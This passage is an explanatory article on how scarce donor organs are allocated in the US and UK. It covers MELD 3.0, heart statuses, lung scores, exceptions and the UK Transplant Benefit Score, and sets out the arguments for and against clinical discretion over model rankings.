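# Clinical discretion and data-driven allocation of scarce medical care

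## How organs are allocated and where clinicians can depart from the model

Organ allocation is the process of deciding which patient gets an organ from a deceased donor. In the United States, the candidates for each organ are ranked mostly by an *allocation model*, a score or set of rules built from patient data. Doctors, hospitals and the agencies that handle donated organs can still use their own judgment to depart from that ranking or to choose the model's inputs, a power called *clinical discretion*. People who want to keep this discretion point to patients whom the models misjudge, while those who want to reduce it argue that hospitals also use it to favor their own patients, so that two equally sick people have different chances of getting an organ.

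Scarcity makes the dispute sharper. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026), about 100,000 people are on the US waiting list at any given time, most of them needing a kidney, while hospitals performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025.

A place on such a list has value only relative to the other places. Suppose one liver becomes available and five compatible patients are waiting for it. If a hospital gets extra points for the patient in fourth place and she moves to first, three people each drop a place, though their doctors had no part in the decision. If all five got the same extra points, nobody would move. In this sense allocation is zero-sum. The total health benefit can still vary, since the same liver may give one recipient many more years than another, and an organ that takes too long to place may help nobody. A departure from the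 ranking can therefore raise or lower the total benefit, but either way it leaves another patient worse off.

### From donor to recipient

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the US allocation rules. Its members include the transplant hospitals and the regional organizations that recover organs. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* (Quader, Patel and colleagues, 2025) traces the network's origin to the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984. The OPTN answers to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal health agency.

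When a hospital patient becomes a potential liver donor, the local organ procurement organization (OPO) gets involved. OpenAnesthesia's *Graft Allocation and Recipient Selection for Liver Transplantation* explains that the OPO works with the family and the hospital, and takes over the donor's care and the recovery of the organs once it has authorization. The search for a recipient usually starts before the recovery surgery. OPO staff enter the donor's details into a national computer system, which screens out incompatible candidates and ranks the rest in a list called the *match run*. Nobody exercises judgment when the system produces this list, but it uses diagnoses, test results and priority levels that the transplant hospitals supplied earlier.

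The OPO then offers the liver to the hospital of the first candidate, where the transplant team has to decide quickly whether the organ suits the patient. If the team refuses, the OPO goes to the next candidate, down a list that can run to hundreds of names. The organ deteriorates once it has lost its blood supply. If the team accepts, surgeons recover the liver, inspect it and send it on, and the receiving surgeon makes the final decision in the operating room. If the intended recipient turns out to be too ill or the organ doesn't fit, federal rules let the transplant program give it to someone else rather than waste it.

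### How the models rank patients

Liver allocation relies on MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which ranks candidates by their predicted risk of death without a transplant. (Patients with sudden liver failure go ahead of the MELD list under a separate urgent status.) The current version, MELD 3.0, comes from OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022) and took effect on July 13, 2023. For an adult the formula is:

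MELD = 6 + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 1.33 if the candidate is female

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin, a pigment that a failing liver does not clear, and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, are in milligrams per deciliter. INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Sodium is in millimoles per liter, and albumin, a protein the liver makes, is in grams per deciliter. Values of bilirubin, INR and creatinine below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 3 counts as 3. Sodium values outside the range 125 to 137, and albumin values outside 1.5 to 3.5, are set to the nearest limit. The result is rounded to a whole number and cannot exceed 40.

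A woman with bilirubin 4.0, INR 1.8, creatinine 1.5, sodium 132 and albumin 2.8 has a MELD score of 27. Her bilirubin adds 6.3 points, her INR 5.3, her creatinine 4.5, her low sodium 4.1 and her low albumin 1.3. The formula's two negative terms subtract 1.7 and 0.5. The constant of 6 and the 1.33 points added for women bring the total to about 26.7 before rounding. A man with the same blood tests would score 25. Women get the extra points because creatinine tends to understate their kidney disease, as they have less muscle on average.

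Treatment can affect the score. A candidate who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week automatically gets the maximum creatinine value of 3, which would raise this woman's score from 27 to 34. The formula's other inputs are blood test results, which may be nearly normal in a patient with a small liver cancer even as the tumor grows toward the point at which a transplant can no longer cure it.

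Hearts work differently. Since October 2018 adult candidates have fallen into six *statuses*, with status 1 the most urgent. The table gives typical ways to qualify, not the full criteria. The last two columns show how the 17,116 adults who joined the list between November 2018 and December 2022 entered it, as counted by Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*

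| Heart status | Typical ways to qualify | Entered by standard criteria | Entered by exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO, a machine that does the work of heart and lungs; surgically implanted support for both ventricles that ties the patient to the hospital | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 2 | Balloon pump in the aorta; pump threaded in through a blood vessel | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| 3 | High-dose heart drugs with continuous monitoring; clotting or infection in an implanted pump | 8.0% | 3.0% |
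| 4 | Stable on an implanted pump; lower-dose heart drugs; some diagnoses, such as congenital heart disease | 30.8% | 5.9% |
| 5 | Waiting for another organ as well | 3.3% | none |
| 6 | All other active candidates | 18.7% | none |

The tiers rank candidates by risk, at least near the top. Coemans and colleagues compared how fast candidates died or left the list because they had become too sick or otherwise unsuitable. Among those who met the standard criteria, this happened about 43 times as fast in status 1 as in status 6, about 10 times as fast in status 2, and 2.6 times as fast in status 3. The rate in status 4 did not differ significantly from that in status 6.

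But a patient's tier depends largely on the treatment they are getting. A temporary balloon pump can qualify a patient for status 2, while a patient who is doing well on a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a durable implanted pump, belongs in status 4. This is reasonable because doctors mostly use temporary pumps in patients who are getting worse quickly. However, it also creates a conflict of interest, because the doctor who chooses the pump works for the hospital that is trying to get the heart.

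OPTN has kept adjusting the criteria. New requirements for the two main status 2 devices have been in force since September 10, 2025, according to OPTN's *Policies*. A further change, described in Messick's (2025) *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device*, would move patients up to status 3 after six years on an LVAD and to status 2 after eight. OPTN first scheduled this change for September 2026, but by August 2026 it was no longer among the pending items in OPTN's *Notices of Approved Actions*. It may have taken effect early or been dropped.

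Lung allocation uses a score rather than tiers. Since March 2023, a scheme called continuous distribution has given each candidate a *composite allocation score*, a weighted sum of several attributes with a maximum of 100. OPTN changed the weights on May 7, 2026. The figures in the table come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Attribute | Maximum points before | Maximum points since May 2026 |
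|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant (less survival, more points) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a match hard to find | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Earlier living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness of donor hospital to transplant hospital | 10 | 15 |

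Urgency points rise steeply as predicted survival without a transplant falls. If a model predicts that a candidate will live *d* of the next 365 days without a transplant, the candidate gets 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24 points. A candidate predicted to live half a year gets 3.9 points, and one predicted to live 73 days gets 11.9. Points for survival after transplant grow in proportion to the predicted days. The composite score therefore combines two statistical predictions with other factors, and the weights given to each are value judgments. OPTN drew on what it called revealed preference analyses to set some of the original weights, as Valapour describes, and then asked for further modeling before settling the rest.

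The 2026 change shows how much a weight can affect a candidate's ranking. Under the new distance formula, a candidate whose hospital is 400 nautical miles from the donor gets 12.75 points, and one at 1,000 miles gets 3.75. That 9-point gap is nearly twice what a candidate can earn for having blood type O. Under the old formulas, the same extra 600 miles lowered a candidate's score by about 1.25 points. RT Magazine, reporting on a study from the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, gave a modeled estimate that the new weight may displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates. Those candidates would lose their place because others moved ahead of them, even though nobody had judged them less sick.

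OPTN changed the model to shorten trips and put fewer hospitals near the top of each match run, because OPOs had been departing from the lung ranking more often since 2023. The medical experts on OPTN's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change, according to *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation*, by the patient group Lung Transplant Foundation. The Board passed it as an emergency measure that expires after twelve months, in May 2027, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it.

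Plans to give other organs a composite score have stalled for the same reason. HRSA's *A Year in Review* reports that the agency told OPTN to pause related continuous distribution work until it had dealt with allocation outside the ranking. As of late 2026, livers are still allocated by MELD 3.0 and adult hearts by the six statuses, each with its amendments. Kidneys are allocated by an older points system that gives heavy weight to waiting time.

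### Where judgment enters

The earliest and least visible decision is whether to put a patient on the waiting list. Each transplant hospital must have written selection criteria, but it sets its own, and no outside panel rules on individual refusals. A patient refused at one hospital can sometimes get a transplant at another, a kidney specialist told ABC News, and some patients with the means to travel register at two. The usual measures of a program's performance start at listing, so they capture little about patients who are never listed.

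Once a patient is on the list, the treating doctors choose treatments that may count toward priority. The heart statuses are the clearest example, but dialysis also counts toward MELD, and oxygen needs and ventilation count toward the lung score. For hearts, the program has to submit a form justifying the status with clinical measurements and renew the highest statuses every week or two. OPTN can ask for the records behind any entry. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, argue that this still leaves doctors too much room, and they propose random audits with penalties for device use that a board finds clinically unjustified. Enforcement is hard because a measurement can show that a patient qualified for a pump without showing whether the doctor would have used one if it had not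 raised the patient's priority.

An *exception* is a more open request, in which the hospital asks for a higher priority for a candidate who does not qualify for it by the standard criteria. Under the heart rule, which Coemans and colleagues quote, the transplant physician must judge on sound medical grounds that the patient's need is about as urgent as that of others at the requested status, and that the patient would benefit about as much from a transplant. For livers, the ground for an exception is that MELD does not accurately reflect the patient's urgency, according to OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance for Multivisceral Transplant Candidates*.

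A *review board*, a panel of transplant professionals, approves or denies requests for exceptions. A liver candidate gets the exception score only after the board approves the request, but a heart candidate can hold the higher status during the review and may receive a heart before the board decides.

The size of an exception matters as well as its timing. For many liver exceptions, the hospital argues that its patient belongs in a category, but OPTN's rules set the score relative to the median MELD of recent recipients around the donor hospital. OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect Sept. 25* (2025) gives the example of a score 3 points below that median, so a candidate competes at 25 where the median is 28 and at 28 where it is 31. A heart exception, by contrast, moves a patient up by whole tiers.

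In *out-of-sequence allocation*, the OPO places an organ with someone other than the next candidate on the match run. Anagnostides and colleagues say official policy authorizes this when the OPO sees a risk of losing the organ to delay. Other sources describe stricter limits. OPTN states that OPOs must offer lungs in match order. The Alliance, an organization for people who work in donation and transplantation, warned OPOs that only transplant programs may use the federal "wastage" provision, and that OPOs had no approved scheme for expedited placement. OPTN (2025) has kept open a route for such schemes until the end of 2026, but each one needs the Board's approval and a time limit. An OPO that skips candidates to save a kidney may therefore have a sound medical reason and still be breaking the rules.

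The practice spread quickly after 2020, and oversight has been catching up. An OPTN contractor reviews the match runs that end in a transplant and investigates possible violations. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *HHS reforms organ procurement* that HRSA has added a public dashboard that flags skipped patients. Sanctions are less settled, and HRSA is working on a regulation that would let the US health secretary directly enforce certain critical OPTN policies for the first time, according to its *July 2026 update* (2026).

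The last decision, whether to refuse an offered organ, belongs to the transplant team. Unlike the other decisions, a refusal gives the patient's turn to the next candidate, while the patient keeps waiting for a better organ, which may not come. Hospitals vary widely in these decisions. The specialist quoted by ABC News cited a study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between centers in how quickly kidney patients get a transplant. He attributed this partly to some surgeons' experience with kidneys that others turn away.

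Transplant programs are checked on their average results, and nobody outside the hospital decides whether a particular refusal was right. Twice a year the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyzes the national data, publishes ratings of each program for deaths on the waiting list, speed of transplant and survival of the new organ at one year. Anagnostides and colleagues worry that the survival rating encourages caution, since one failed transplant can hurt a program's rating more than one success helps it. They also found that small heart centers accept offers at a rate nearly 50% higher than large ones. That fits their explanation that large centers get plenty of offers and wait for safer matches, though centers of different sizes may also treat different patients.

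### What counts as an edge case

The argument for discretion relies on the *edge case*: a patient whose need or likely benefit the model estimates wrongly because the case is rare, new or depends on facts the model does not use. Edge cases are easy to confuse with ordinary prediction error. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 20% chance of dying within three months, and twenty of them die. The estimate was right for the group, even though it looks too low in hindsight for the twenty who died, and perhaps nobody could have identified them beforehand. A doctor who asked for extra priority for one of the hundred without a particular reason would be guessing.

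In an edge case, the doctor can explain before the outcome is known what sets this patient apart from others with the same score and why that difference changes the risk or the benefit. The doctor may still be wrong, but a review board can weigh that reason against evidence, which it cannot do with a hunch.

Some heart transplant candidates have hearts too stiff to fill properly, were born with malformed hearts, or have dangerous rhythms or chest pain that no treatment relieves. Durable pumps often cannot help them. The rules before 2018 gave priority largely to patients on devices, so hospitals often had to use exceptions to move these other patients up the waiting list, as Quader and colleagues note. The six-status system then gave several of these diagnoses a standard way into status 4.

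The new rules account for patients with congenital heart disease at status 4 but still treat them as edge cases at status 3. Coemans and colleagues found that these patients made up 8.7% of those who entered status 4 by the standard criteria and 0.3% of those who entered by exception. At status 3, where the criteria still depend on devices and drugs, they made up 1.0% of standard entrants and 12.0% of exceptions. The rules for liver allocation now account for liver cancer in a similar way. MELD scores still do not reflect tumors, but OPTN has written standard exception criteria for them.

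Other edge cases exist only because the model omits facts that are already recorded. Heart programs must report extensive risk data for their candidates, but the instructions in OPTN's *Adult Heart and HeartLung Status 1-6 Justification Form Risk Stratification Data* state that these data do not affect a candidate's place on a match. The ranking could use such data. In a study of 7,706 people, the preprint *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System* combined the statuses with six further characteristics, including kidney function, diabetes and a previous transplant, and reported correct predictions for more than 80% of deaths within six months. A patient whose risk is reflected in creatinine rather than in the choice of pump is an edge case for the six statuses but might be an ordinary case for a better model. Adding recorded data would not solve the problem for a disease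 with only a few dozen recorded cases, or for a treatment so new that nobody knows yet how its patients fare.

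## The case for keeping clinical discretion

One argument for discretion is that allocation models use very little information about each patient. The heart statuses sort thousands of people into six tiers, and MELD 3.0 uses only five blood tests, recent dialysis and sex. A patient's doctor knows far more, including things that affect how long the patient can safely wait. Anagnostides and colleagues want to narrow discretion, but they fairly describe the opposing view that experienced clinicians notice "unquantifiable or subtle cues" that an algorithm misses, and that discretion is a safeguard that lets them act on those cues.

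The view also applies to some of what critics call gaming. Suppose a doctor gives a heart patient a balloon pump mainly to move him up to status 2. If the patient really is as likely to die as others in status 2, an accurate model would have put him there too, and a defender would say the doctor corrected a faulty rule. But balloon pumps can cause bleeding and cut off blood flow to the abdominal organs, as Anagnostides and colleagues point out. An exception request is safer because it changes the patient's rank without changing his treatment, which is a good reason to allow such requests.

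The same paper shows how coarse a tier can be. Among the most urgent heart candidates listed between 2010 and 2024 who died waiting, a quarter died within 13 days and another quarter lived more than 118 days. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that the top tier mixes patients in immediate danger with more stable ones. Some of the variation in survival time is surely due to chance, which no doctor could have foreseen.

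### Four ways a model can misjudge a patient

The easiest failure to repair is a *missing variable*, a fact that affects the patient's risk but is not in the formula. For example, until 2023 the US liver score used creatinine but ignored sex, which was a problem for women with failing kidneys. Once someone notices the omission, they can add the missing fact to the formula.

*Rare conditions* are harder for a statistical model, which needs many similar patients to learn from. In familial amyloid polyneuropathy, an inherited disease, the liver makes a faulty protein that slowly destroys the nerves. The liver otherwise works well, so a patient who is losing the ability to walk can have a nearly normal MELD score. A specialist in the disease can still explain what will happen to this patient.

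A model can also go out of date when medical practice changes after its data were collected. OPTN (2025) reviewed liver cancer exception forms from the first six months after an update to the treatment options. Four forms listed histotripsy, a new treatment that breaks up tumors with focused ultrasound, and 44 listed "Other." Older data cannot show how histotripsy changes the chance that a tumor will keep growing. A doctor who has used it may be better able to judge its effect, although four cases would be little evidence for a doctor too.

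Finally, a model may have the *wrong target*, meaning that it accurately predicts something other than the patient's main harm. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven UK patient groups, includes the account of a patient with primary biliary cholangitis, a bile duct disease, who itched day and night, could barely sleep, could not hold a job and waited two years for a liver. Ranking patients by risk of death would have placed this patient low even if the predictions were perfect, because death was not close. More data would not fix that, because somebody still has to decide how much weight to give years of misery against another patient's risk of dying. The patient groups concede that quality of life is hard to compare across diseases.

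### Liver cancer: from exception to rule

For patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, the MELD score both omits a relevant variable and predicts the wrong outcome. A man with a scarred but working liver and a single 3-centimeter tumor might have a bilirubin of 1.2, an INR of 1.1, a creatinine of 0.9, a sodium of 139 and an albumin of 3.8. Bilirubin and INR each add less than a point to the formula's constant of 6, and the other tests add nothing, so his MELD score is 8, close to the minimum.

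That score probably predicts correctly that he is unlikely to die in the next three months. But surgeons generally offer a transplant only while the cancer is within certain limits, because a larger cancer is more likely to return in the new liver. The usual limits, the Milan criteria, allow one tumor of up to 5 centimeters or up to three tumors of up to 3 centimeters each, with no spread. If his 3-centimeter tumor doubled in volume every six months without treatment, it would pass 5 centimeters, a 4.6-fold increase in volume, in about 13 months. He might still feel well then, but he would have lost his best chance of a cure.

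Liver cancer patients who are candidates for a transplant typically have low MELD scores. *Matching Graft Quality to Recipient's Disease Severity Based on the Survival Benefit* cites French figures for 2013, in which 75.7% of these candidates scored below 15 and 90.2% scored below 20. If patients had been ranked by MELD alone, most of these candidates would have waited behind patients with failing livers while their tumors grew.

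The United States gave liver cancer patients extra priority when it adopted MELD in 2002, and then kept revising the amount. *Current Treatment Approaches to HCC with a Special Consideration to Transplantation* (2016) describes how an early revision removed the extra priority for tumors under 2 centimeters, because there was no evidence that patients with them were more likely to drop off the waiting list. Under the revised rules, a single tumor of 2 to 5 centimeters, or up to three smaller ones, earned 22 points, the MELD score that corresponds to a 15% risk of death within three months.

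OPTN has since begun making most of these candidates wait six months before the extra priority begins, which gives doctors time to see whether a tumor is aggressive. The standard criteria now also cover patients whose tumors once exceeded the Milan limits but shrank to within them after treatment, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023) explains.

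Reviewers used to assess every MELD exception request by hand, Scott Biggins says in UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026). Biggins directs the liver transplant program at UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital system, and chairs OPTN's liver committee. Under a policy in force since December 10, 2025, candidates who meet specific clinical criteria for any of nine diagnoses get the exception automatically.

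| Diagnosis approved automatically | Harm that MELD largely misses |
|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | The tumor grows until a transplant can no longer cure it |
| Hilar cholangiocarcinoma | Cancer spreads from the bile ducts where they leave the liver |
| Hepatopulmonary syndrome | Liver disease alters blood vessels in the lungs and lowers blood oxygen |
| Portopulmonary hypertension | Liver disease raises the pressure in the arteries of the lungs and strains the heart |
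| Familial amyloid polyneuropathy | A protein made in the liver damages the nerves and often the heart |
| Primary hyperoxaluria | The liver makes too much oxalate, which destroys the kidneys |
| Metabolic disease | An inherited defect lets toxic substances build up in the blood |
| Cystic fibrosis | Lung disease gets worse alongside the liver disease |
| Hepatic artery thrombosis | A clot blocks the artery that supplies a newly transplanted liver |

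This history gives supporters of discretion a second argument, which is that exception requests can show where a model needs correcting as well as help individual patients. If many hospitals send in similar requests for the same reason, a committee can compare the cases, write guidance for reviewers and eventually turn the guidance into criteria that a computer can check. This process continues in OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Updates Related to Transplant Oncology*, which proposes changes to the guidance on cancer.

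Many cases still fall outside the standard criteria. UPMC's article describes an analysis, co-authored by Biggins, of 4,179 liver cancer requests that went to the review board between July 2022 and July 2024 because they did not qualify automatically. The board approved 84% and denied 15%. At the time of the request, denied patients' average level of alpha-fetoprotein, a blood marker of the cancer, was nearly three times that of approved patients (44.9 against 15.5 nanograms per milliliter). Biggins sees this as evidence that reviewers were still identifying patients whose cancer was too aggressive for a transplant from a deceased donor. The figures fit that explanation, but tumor features alone cannot show whether the approved patients needed the priority they got.

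Some evidence suggests that the correction went too far. Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann (2020) reported in *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time* that 20% to 25% of US liver recipients had exception points for this cancer. With so many exceptions, errors in their size affect everybody else on the list. *Fair is fair* (2017) argued that exceptions had steadily raised the median MELD score needed for a transplant, and that cancer patients with exceptions did better than other candidates.

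*Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3* (2024), a study from Atlantic Canada, examined the effect of lowering liver cancer patients' priority in a transplant program. Until 2020 the program gave these patients a flat 22 points. It then switched to three points below the median MELD score at transplant, and deaths among candidates without liver cancer fell. A before-and-after comparison of one program cannot rule out other causes, but one would expect this result when patients compete for the same livers. The doctors were right that MELD did not account for the tumor, but working out how many points a tumor should be worth took years of data on whole groups of patients.

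### MELD's sex gap

The error in women's scores was smaller for each patient and much harder to see. A German study, *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* (2025), compared men and women who received livers and were not on dialysis. The women had a lower estimated filtration rate, which is a better guide than creatinine to how much blood the kidneys clean. Their rate was 52.1 milliliters per minute, against 69.0 for the men. But their creatinine was also lower, at 0.94 milligrams per deciliter against 1.04, which would normally suggest healthier kidneys.

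When the researchers corrected creatinine for sex, the women's figure rose from 0.94 to 1.19. The original MELD formula treats 0.94 as 1, which adds no points, while 1.19 would add about 1.7. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (2026) reports that MELD-Na, the version used in the United States before MELD 3.0, underestimated women's risk by up to 2.4 points. That is enough to put a woman behind several men who are less likely to die.

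MELD 3.0 added the 1.33 points for women, included albumin and lowered the maximum creatinine value. Overall accuracy barely changed. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* (2026) gives a C-index of 0.869 for predicting death within three months, against 0.862 for MELD-Na. But the new formula moved 8.8% of the patients who had died waiting into a higher category, and most of them were women. The C-index averages over all pairs of patients, so a model can score almost as well as its replacement while consistently ranking one group too low.

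MELD 3.0 adds about 1.3 points to women's scores, which is an average correction. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* (2024) notes that the gap due to creatinine ranges from 0.5 to 4.9 points, depending on how well the kidneys work. A woman at the bottom of that range now gets about 0.8 points too many, while a woman at the top is still about 3.6 points short. Doctors for the woman at the top could use a measurement of her kidney function to make a specific argument for an exception.

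A rival score, GEMA-Na, is meant to solve the problem within the formula by replacing creatinine with an estimate of kidney filtration. In the study's national cohort, MELD 3.0 moved up more women than GEMA-Na did, but those women were less likely to die or become too sick for a transplant than the women GEMA-Na moved up. Critics object that GEMA-Na's kidney estimate depends partly on whether the patient has moderate or severe fluid in the abdomen, which brings a doctor's judgment back into the score.

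It is unclear how much the US revision has helped. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* found that average 180-day survival on the waiting list was lower for both sexes after MELD 3.0 took effect, and that women were still at a disadvantage. Other things changed over the same period, so the formula may not have caused the decline, but these data do not show the hoped-for gain for women.

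### The UK Transplant Benefit Score

The United Kingdom's experience is the most troubling example for people who would rely on a model alone. In March 2018 the public body in charge, NHS Blood and Transplant, began offering most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. It ranks most adults by a *Transplant Benefit Score*:

Transplant Benefit Score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

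Both predictions cover only five years. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes benefit as a compromise between helping the sickest patients first and giving each liver to the person who would live longest with it. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

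The five-year limit works against younger patients. Suppose that without a transplant a 65-year-old would live 300 days and a 30-year-old 900 days. With a transplant, the model predicts that each would live about 1,600 of the next 1,826 days. The older patient's score is 1,300 and the younger patient's is 700, so the older patient gets the liver. If the transplant would let the older patient live 12 more years and the younger one 35, the younger patient would gain far more. One can still defend the choice on the ground that the older patient is in more immediate danger, but the score was supposed to serve a different goal.

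Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why this happens so often in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The algorithm predicts survival over only five years, and about 85% of recipients live that long, so predicted survival with a transplant is around four and a half years for nearly everyone. The ranking therefore depends mostly on predicted survival without a transplant, and younger people tend to survive longer without one. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger patients. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that by 2023 younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

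Narayanan and colleagues also retell the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, whom the *Financial Times* had interviewed. She learned of the score by accident, then found that her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal against it. Her case is a very strong one for discretion because the fault was known, it affected an identifiable patient, and nobody treating her could correct her rank.

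The score's results for cancer patients were even stranger. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, reported that these patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. Cancer patients were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. The researchers then added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease, changing nothing else. A small tumor roughly doubled predicted survival without a transplant, and a large one raised it by about half. These longer survival predictions lowered the patients' priority.

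Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error arose because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A reader's comment under their essay cites a reply in which Raj and colleagues defend the score. They point out that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify a lower priority for some of them, but it does not explain why adding a tumor to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen predicted survival.

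Patients at first did better on average under the UK's National Liver Offering Scheme. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop the scheme, reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in its first two years and that survival after listing improved. Later results were mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, shows that between 6% and 12% of patients died or deteriorated too far for a transplant within a year of listing, depending on the year they joined the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme.

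NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the score in October 2022 in response to the problem with cancer patients. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. It also has a separate list for patients whom the score does not suit because their main problem is something other than liver failure or cancer, such as the patient with the unbearable itch. A computer randomly assigns about one liver in ten to that list, where patients are ranked by waiting time.

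Another tier covers people with long-term liver disease who suddenly develop organ failure. About 70% of them used to die within 28 days, according to National Health Executive's *NHS liver transplant innovation could usher in global change*. These patients rarely reached the transplant list before the tier existed, so a model would have had little past data for estimating how much a transplant would help them.

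The age problem has lasted longer, and the October 2025 rules still use age in the score. A draft national review recommended a score based on need, with no unadjusted use of age, standard exception points for certain diagnoses and an appeals process. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response from September 2025, backed all these recommendations and complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Manas (2025) wrote in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by the turn of the year the review was complete and implementation was about to begin. Ian Rowe, one of its two leaders, co-wrote the paper that exposed the cancer error.

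Doctors kept one kind of discretion throughout. When a donor dies after the heart stops, rather than from brain death, the liver goes to a transplant center, which chooses the recipient. These livers made up about a quarter of UK liver transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often affects young adults, because clinicians could use them to help patients with low scores. But NHS Blood and Transplant estimates that such a liver is about twice as likely to fail. A patient disadvantaged by the national score may therefore get a transplant sooner only by accepting a riskier organ.

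### Do clinicians find the patients whom models miss?

None of these failures proves that doctors would have corrected them. Whether they would have depends a good deal on what they could see. A tumor, for example, shows up on a scan, and a doctor can explain why it makes a MELD score of 8 misleading for this patient. This has the same structure as the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, in which one decisive fact justifies overruling a formula.

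No doctor could detect an average error of two points in women's scores from a few dozen patients with widely varying outcomes. US hospitals could request exceptions throughout the two decades before MELD 3.0 changed the formula, but the error was still there at the end of that period. In the UK, a patient group spotted the age problem by looking at how the score would work, and researchers confirmed the cancer problem by simulation.

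Even doctors who are good at spotting patients the model ranks too low may request extra priority too often. Suppose the model ranks 50 of 1,000 candidates too low and the other 950 correctly. Doctors request exceptions for 40 of the 50, but also for 10% of the 950. Only 40 of their 135 requests, or about 30%, are then justified. For at least half to be justified, doctors could request exceptions for no more than about 4% of the correctly ranked patients.

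Supporters can reply that doctors don't request priority at random. Requests that must rest on a specific finding, such as low blood oxygen or a growing tumor, should produce far fewer false alarms. This reply works well for most of the diagnoses in the table above, but less well for the subtle cues that the general argument emphasizes. Doctors also see mainly their own patients, while a request for priority is a claim about how one patient compares with patients at other hospitals. Data on how patients with exceptions fare while waiting can test that claim.

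Discretion also does not always show where a model needs to be fixed. OPTN could count the four histotripsy cases because hospitals had filled in a form for each. A UK center that chooses a patient for a liver does not have to persuade a national board that the score was wrong, so its choices are less likely to lead to a better score. Exception requests also reveal only the problems that doctors have noticed, so if nobody makes them for a group of patients, the records will not show that the model is failing that group.

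## The case for replacing discretion with data-driven rules

People who want to replace discretion with rules can accept that allocation models misjudge some patients. But they doubt that transplant centers will correct only those mistakes, because each center works for its own patients and never meets the people it moves down the list. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't assume that any doctor is corrupt.

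### The incentive to upgrade

Doctors' first duty is to the patients they are treating. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, an ethics paper, describes this duty as so strong that even well-intentioned doctors may be unable to weigh it properly against fairness to everyone else. The person who loses out is what the paper calls a "statistical victim", someone the doctor could not name. Transplant centers also benefit from doing more transplants, which bring in money and prestige and dilute the effect of a few bad outcomes on the averages that regulators watch.

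Because priority is relative, an upgrade for one patient pushes others down. The center benefits, while most of the patients pushed down are at other centers. So if centers have the power to raise priority for misjudged patients, they will probably use it for borderline patients too. OPTN defines manipulation narrowly, as treatment that doctors start, continue or step up for the sole purpose of gaining priority. The argument does not depend on manipulation of this kind. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient needs a pump, but knows that it would also get the patient a heart sooner, will probably choose the pump more often than a doctor who doesn't know this.

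Centers that hold back then put their own patients at a disadvantage. Suppose two centers each have a heart patient who could manage without a temporary pump, and one heart is about to become available. A transplant would add 10 years to either patient's life. If neither center uses a pump, each patient has a 50% chance of getting the heart. If only one center does, its patient's chance rises to 80% and the other patient's falls to 20%. If both do, each patient's chance is again 50%. Complications from the pump shorten a patient's life by one year on average. The numbers are invented. The table gives the expected years gained by center A's patient, then by center B's.

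| | B uses no pump | B uses a pump |
|---|---|---|
| A uses no pump | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A uses a pump | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

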